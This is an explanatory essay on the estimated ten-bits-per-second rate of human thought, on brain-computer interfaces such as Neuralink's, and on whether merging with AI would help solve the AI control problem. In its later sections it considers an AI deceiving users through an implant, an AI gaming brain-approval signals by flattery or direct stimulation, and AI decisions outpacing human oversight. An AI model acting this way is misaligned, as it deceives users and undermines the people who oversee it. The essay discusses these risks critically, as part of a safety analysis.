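The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that each light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every hundred million. The ratio is smaller when measured at the optic nerve, because the retina compresses the picture before sending it on. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of ten million bits per second for the optic nerve, which is still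 about a million times the rate of behaviour. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

In a section called "The Musk illusion", Zheng and Meister quote Musk's 2018 complaint that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that fingers are too slow. They think he has mistaken the many thoughts he could have next for thoughts he is actually having. At 10 bits per second, a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and it can feel as if all of them were going on at once, but they happen one after another. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at only about 10 bits per second through the implant.

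Both sides put the rate at ten bits per second, the figure Musk gave in Dubai, but they disagree about its cause. If hands and mouths are the bottleneck, bypassing them should raise the rate enormously. But most of an implant's capacity will go unused if people form and choose their thoughts at that pace.

The speedcuber is good evidence that thought is slow, because he spends about as long studying the cube as solving it. If his hands were the main limit, solving should take much longer than studying. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck". Even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one at a time, though they would gain a great deal from exploring several at once. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount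 of neural engineering" may be able to bypass the limit.

However, these tasks could not detect a faster inner stream that never reached memory or action, because every one of them ends with a person doing or recalling something. Researchers have only measured input and output through a normal body at length, and measuring any such stream directly would take an unusual interface.

### Replies from other researchers

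Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, but he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection matters to someone who wants to walk in an exoskeleton, but it gives little support to Musk's case because people don't use these unconscious signals to communicate with an AI.

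Matt Angle runs Paradromics, which makes a rival implant and promotes its high data rate, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, recorded ten times a second. This is too high as a measure of what people choose because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely, much like assuming that a typist is equally likely to press any key.

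Angle's better argument is that a device may need high bandwidth even to extract information at a low rate. A speed camera, for example, must take a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate holds only a few characters. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people can still speak, so they could dictate text and steer an exoskeleton with a few spoken commands. Angle replies that people want to control their own movements, not just get a task done, and that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing.

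Both points support building better implants for patients, but not the idea that people could think or communicate thousands of times faster. Angle himself says that Zheng and Meister's figures overturn the view that the body holds the mind back. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device in *Think Fast*, but that figure is a hardware benchmark and doesn't show a person making choices at that rate.

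Boxuan Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) comes closest to reconciling the two sides. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, separates three quantities that are often lumped together as "bandwidth": the neural activity an interface can record, the part of it that software can decode, and the part that the user selects and confirms as what they meant. Each is smaller than the one before. Neuralink's Link sends about a third of a megabit per second, while its users convey about ten bits per second. Three Links together would already send the megabit per second that Musk forecast, without helping anyone communicate faster.

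The need to confirm which words the user means to send limits the most ambitious versions of the idea. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, are reading it, or have just decided not to say it. A decoder that sent every active word would be fast, but much of its output would be words the user didn't mean to send.

Jiang still expects gains from better recordings, which reduce errors, and from software that predicts the next word, which reduces the number of selections the user has to make. As fewer errors and selections remain to be eliminated, forming an intention takes up a larger share of the time, so each further improvement in the interface helps less. There is slight evidence of this in BrainGate's 2017 trial, where one participant's performance differed by about 30 per cent between copying text and composing it. Jiang offers no new measurements, though,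 and the argument that the brain's timing evolved to suit the body's muscles is suggestive at best.

To keep up with an AI, a person also has to understand what it produces. Xie and Alanwar cite a reading speed of about 238 words a minute for non-fiction, and the chatbot writing 100 words a second produces that much in under three seconds. An implant that only records from the brain, as the Link does, would not help people read faster. Slow human output also matters less as AI gets better at acting on short requests like Kenneth's. Musk told Fridman that a phone's biggest problem is working out what its owner wants, and good software can solve part of that problem without surgery.

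### What would settle it

Neuralink could test this with an existing participant who has close to a thousand working electrodes. It could refit the decoder using only a random half of them, measure the person's rate again, and then do the same with a quarter and an eighth. If the rate keeps rising with the number of electrodes, the channel is still limiting the person's rate. If it levels off at a few hundred, something else is the limit, perhaps the task itself, since a Webgrid player has to find each square before steering to it.

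A test of Musk's larger claim would have to use people's own messages. Participants would answer open questions through a speech implant, then review the text without time pressure and mark the words they had meant to say. Only those words would count, each weighted by how hard it was to predict from the words before it, so that easy guesses by the decoder's language model would add little to the score. Researchers would score able-bodied people's spoken answers the same way for comparison.

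If Zheng and Meister are right, implant users should stop improving at about the rate of speech. If Jiang is right, they could go somewhat beyond it before the gains flatten out. Musk's argument depends on the rate continuing to climb as the hardware improves. Even 200 confirmed bits per second, about five times the rate Zheng and Meister list for speech, would be very hard to reconcile with the claim that thought is slow.

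## Whether merging with AI would reduce the danger from it

If Musk is right about bandwidth, a future implant could let people send their thoughts to a computer a thousand times faster than they can speak. They could then give an AI much more detailed instructions. Whether they would also be safer depends on the AI's goals and on what "merging" means, since advocates use the word for at least three different things.

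### What advocates mean by merging

The most modest version of merging gives people quicker control of an AI that stays a tool. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain-computer interfaces as a way for anyone to "seamlessly interact with AI". Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband picks up the wearer's confusion about a chart, a model turns it into a written request, and an AI agent relabels the chart. Bashkansky, who had just joined Conduit, a company trying to decode thoughts without surgery, describes such an AI as an "extension of you", though it would still be a separate system.

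In a second version, the AI becomes an added layer of the person's own mind. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, explain the difference with a calculator, which gives people the right answer without making them better at arithmetic. An added layer would have to improve the person's own thinking, so that a memory or judgement from the AI came to them much as one from the brain does now. Musk usually means something like this. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said in 2018 that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on people's thinking. He wants to wire that layer into the brain.

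The most radical version is gradual replacement, in which machinery takes over the brain's work piece by piece until little living tissue is left. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, described something close to this. He expected people to begin by adding a non-biological layer to their minds, which would eventually do most of their thinking. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

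Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is harder to classify. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he says people could merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains or just by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These are odd examples for an advocate to choose, since he also says he had trouble resisting the algorithms and became addicted to the internet.

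Altman also writes that humans will be the first species to design their own descendants. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes from the essay that even his good outcome would end the human species. That reading is harsh, because Altman presents a successful merge as the alternative to humanity fading away. But he never says how much of a person would be left. His recent language is milder. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his May 2026 tweet about building tools to "augment and elevate people".

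Ashlee Vance's LIFE story uses "the Merge" for the point at which people and machines, and their two kinds of intelligence, "become one", so Vance means at least an added layer.

### How far MindPong goes towards each

| Kind of merging | What it needs beyond Pager's implant | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker control of a tool | Decoding of words or other detailed commands, and an AI agent to act on them | Prototypes, including Neuralink's with Grok |
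| An added layer of the mind | Access to memory and judgement as well as movement, signals written into the brain, and an AI that works with both continuously | Simple sensations, and early experiments on memory |
| Gradual replacement | Devices that do the work of neurons throughout the brain, and some reason to think the person survives | Nothing close to it |

Pager's implant was an early step towards controlling a tool. It used no AI beyond the decoder and sent no signals into his brain.

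Blindsight, Neuralink's planned device for writing signals into the brain, is meant to give blind people some vision. It converts a camera's images into electrical pulses that stimulate the visual cortex and produce spots of light. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that Musk said on 3 December 2026 that the first human implant was imminent. University researchers started writing signals into the brain earlier, and electrodes in Nathan Copeland's sensory cortex have let him feel touch as if on his own paralysed hand.

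Research on memory is closer to what an added layer would need. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center recorded patterns of brain activity in epilepsy patients as they successfully formed memories, then stimulated the same brain area with those patterns. The patients' recall improved by about a third. The stimulation helped them remember pictures they had seen, which is very different from giving them a fact they had never learned.

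Other companies hope to avoid Neuralink's electrodes. Merge Labs, for example, wants to connect with neurons using "molecules instead of electrodes". Altman co-founded it in a personal capacity with several researchers, including Mikhail Shapiro, the Caltech professor who had praised Pager's wireless implant. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was investing. The funding round raised about $250 million and valued the company at roughly $850 million, according to press reports that TechInformed cites. Merge Labs is a research lab, and in its announcement OpenAI described products only as something the lab will "ultimately" make.

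Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up, in September 2026. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles that would travel to the brain, where magnetic coils in a cap would use them to read or stimulate neurons. The company has begun experiments on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

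### Why merging might make people safer

At the 2017 summit in Dubai, Musk said that a high-bandwidth link to the brain would help achieve symbiosis and that it "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to Dezeen. The control problem is how to ensure that an AI more capable than people keeps doing what people want. The usefulness problem is what use people will be once machines can do everything better.

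He did not say how the link would solve the control problem, but it could plausibly do so in three ways. People might follow what the AI was doing closely enough to stop it. The AI might come to share their interests because it was part of them. Or many people with AI-enhanced minds might together keep any single AI, company or government in check.

Musk came closest to the last of these in 2018, when he told Axios that symbiosis would bring about a "democratization of intelligence". He feared that without it, governments and large corporations would hold intelligence in purely digital form. He compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small areas of a world that humans, a more intelligent primate, took over.

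Altman argues that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, so it is better to have "one team" whose members care about each other. Verdict quotes the futurologist Ian Pearson, who thinks merging is the only safe way to build AI smarter than humans, because at least some people need direct access to the same intelligence as the smartest AI.

Hudson (2017) pointed out that Altman's case assumes AIs will want to merge with people. But a hostile AI would have no reason to merge, and any AI that wanted to would already be friendly. Altman could answer that people should merge gradually, before any AI is strong enough to refuse. The argument would then depend on timing and on who controls the process in the meantime.

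### The AI's goals

An AI gets its goals from its training. Connecting it to a brain changes what it can observe and affect, but not its goals. If the AI would deceive people through a screen to get its way, it would have the same reason to deceive them through an implant.

Merging might also give an AI with bad goals better means of causing harm. An implant that only records would give the AI some information about what its user is about to do. One that also writes signals could influence what the user sees, feels or wants. Brain stimulation can already do this by accident. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease has made some patients manic or impulsive. Erler and Müller worry about criminals hijacking a BCI to harm its user or other people, and an AI with bad goals could do the same from inside the system.

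Advocates can reply that the AI in a merged mind would not start out with separate goals. Strad, a self-described newcomer to AI safety, suggests that anchoring a superintelligence to human thoughts and desires might tie its motives to people's more strongly than programming would. Some AI safety researchers have discussed a more practical version, using brain recordings as extra training data about what people value. This could help because people often say things they don't mean or cannot put what they want into words.

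But it would need great care. An AI trained to produce the brain activity that goes with approval could do so by acting well, by flattering its user or, if it can write to the brain, by stimulating the right neurons. The last method might well be the easiest. Developers would have to make sure that the AI pursued what people approve of rather than the signal itself, which is a large part of the control problem that merging was supposed to solve.

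### Whether the human part would matter

A person might still keep a dangerous AI in check by watching what it does and vetoing bad decisions. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, sets out a simple model of why this would be hard. It starts from the assumption that a decision is really the user's only if the processing that settles it takes place in their own brain. In slightly simplified notation:

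amount a person can genuinely decide = g(brain, flow), where flow ≤ brain

"Brain" is how much the brain can process in a given time, "flow" is the information it must exchange with the machine, and g rises with both. Since the flow cannot exceed what the brain can process, the result cannot exceed g(brain, brain), however powerful the machine is.

In a hypothetical case, an AI makes 1,000 important decisions in one second. A person limited to ten bits per second could give at most ten yes-or-no answers in that time, even with no time spent reading the questions, so at least 990 of the decisions would go ahead without an answer.

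Kitamura's model rests on assumptions rather than measurements, and one of them is open to challenge. A minister sets a department's aims and checks some of the results without approving every decision. People could supervise an AI in the same way without a brain implant, but this works only if the AI reports honestly on what it has done.

If the human part of a merged system slows it down and adds nothing, a competitor that removes the human part will win. Something similar happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computer help, because the amateurs were better at managing their machines. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

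AI research shows signs of the same change. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports Anthropic's estimate that its AI, Claude, led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's researchers still direct most of the work, so this is weaker evidence than chess, but the trend is what we would expect if the objection is right.

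Governments could require a human to stay in charge. That might work, but the protection would come from the law rather than the implant, since the law would protect a person at a keyboard just as well.

### Keeping the computer outside the head

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant from computers outside the body, with much less risk and expense. People's eyes already take in data very quickly, and their visual cortex is good at making sense of it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told Verdict something similar.

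niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, points out that Bostrom's chapter is about whether BCIs could produce superintelligence, and doesn't directly address whether the result would be safe. The argument still bears on safety, because surgery is hard to justify if a phone gives nearly the same protection.

Kurzweil disagrees about the phone, calling external devices a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI. He is plainly right about people who cannot speak or use their hands, but Musk's own remark about the tertiary layer counts against him for everyone else. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they rely on it as others rely on memory. If so, a phone can already be an added layer, and putting it in the skull would mainly make it more convenient.

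Merging with an AI would also make it harder to stop using the AI. Someone who suspects that an AI on their laptop is manipulating them can close the laptop and ask a friend. If the AI supplies part of their judgement, they may have to use that same judgement to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether the same person comes out

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who writes about AI and the mind, warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who merge with AI might not survive it. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job, then another, until no neurons are left. If a person is their living brain, they die at some point during the process. They seem to survive if they are instead a pattern of memories and habits of thought, but then a second machine running the same pattern would have an equal claim to be them, and one person can't be two. Schneider adds that nobody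 knows whether chips can support conscious experience.

One possible reply draws on Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character. He held that this continuity comes in degrees and need not involve being strictly the same person. People already change a great deal between the ages of 10 and 70 without regarding it as death.

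This answers Schneider better for small changes than for large ones. If an AI does 99 per cent of the thinking in a merged mind and has its own aims, the original person's character has little influence on what that mind does, however philosophers classify it. Kitamura's model assigns BCIs no identity risk only because it bases the risk entirely on the size of any added brain tissue.

This matters for the claim that merging with AI would save humanity, because the people it was supposed to save might no longer exist after merging. It need not worry someone who uses an implant to move a cursor.

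### Who would control the implant

The largest AI models run in data centres, and an implant can do only a little computing before it heats the brain. So a company would keep the AI that the user's electrodes connect to, and could change it, charge for it or switch it off. This is a practical obstacle to Musk's hope of spreading intelligence widely.

Merging with AI could leave people dependent on the company that supplies it, as has already happened with medical implants. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that Second Sight, an American company, had stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to about 350 blind people, leaving them without repairs or upgrades. Erler and Müller raise a subtler danger, that a company might design an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company. Users would find this harder to notice if the adviser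 were part of their own thinking.

A phone already gives people access to AI without an operation, so it is a better way to spread AI widely than an implant, even though the price of implants could fall as the price of phones did. Regulators could make companies support their devices and let users choose among AI models, which would be good rules for medical implants in any case. If implants gave a large advantage, the first people to have them would gain power over everyone else. Pearson, who favours merging, sees the main risk in "sanctimonious transhumanists" who think they have a right to decide for others.

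### Making people smarter instead

AI safety researchers have offered little developed support for merging. After reviewing the arguments on both sides, niplav concluded that nobody had explained in enough detail how brain-computer interfaces would make AI go well. Erler and Müller likewise find it unclear how Musk's version of merging would come about. There is interest in the wider field, though. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour session in which participants ranked ways that brain technology might help with AI safety, judging each by its likely impact, feasibility, timeline and cost.

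Some researchers who are very worried about AI want to make humans more intelligent without merging them with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might work out how to build a safe superintelligence. This approach avoids the problem of the AI's goals because it starts with people who already have human values, although greater intelligence might change those values. The enhancement could come from genetics as well as electronics.

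It needs a lot of time, so Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. Musk, by contrast, argues that people can survive the AI race only by joining it.

### Whether implants could arrive in time

Neuralink has about thirty recipients. If the number doubled every year, there would be about 480 by late 2030 and half a million by late 2040. Nearly all would presumably be patients, using devices that fall well short of adding a layer to the mind. Walsh told Verdict in 2019 that implants for healthy people were probably many decades away, and that he would be surprised if they got ethical approval.

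Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce such AI before 2029. Another researcher, Ege Erdil, puts the chance at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

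Even if Erdil's slower forecast is right, implants would have to spread far faster than they have so far. Kurzweil himself predicts the merger about sixteen years after human-level AI, which is a long time to leave the control problem unsolved.

AI could shorten the wait for the devices a merge would need. OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' work in neuroscience and device engineering, and AI as capable as Patel forecasts might design in months what would take human engineers decades. But AIs that capable would then be designing devices that go into people's brains, so people would need good reason to trust those AIs before the merge could begin.
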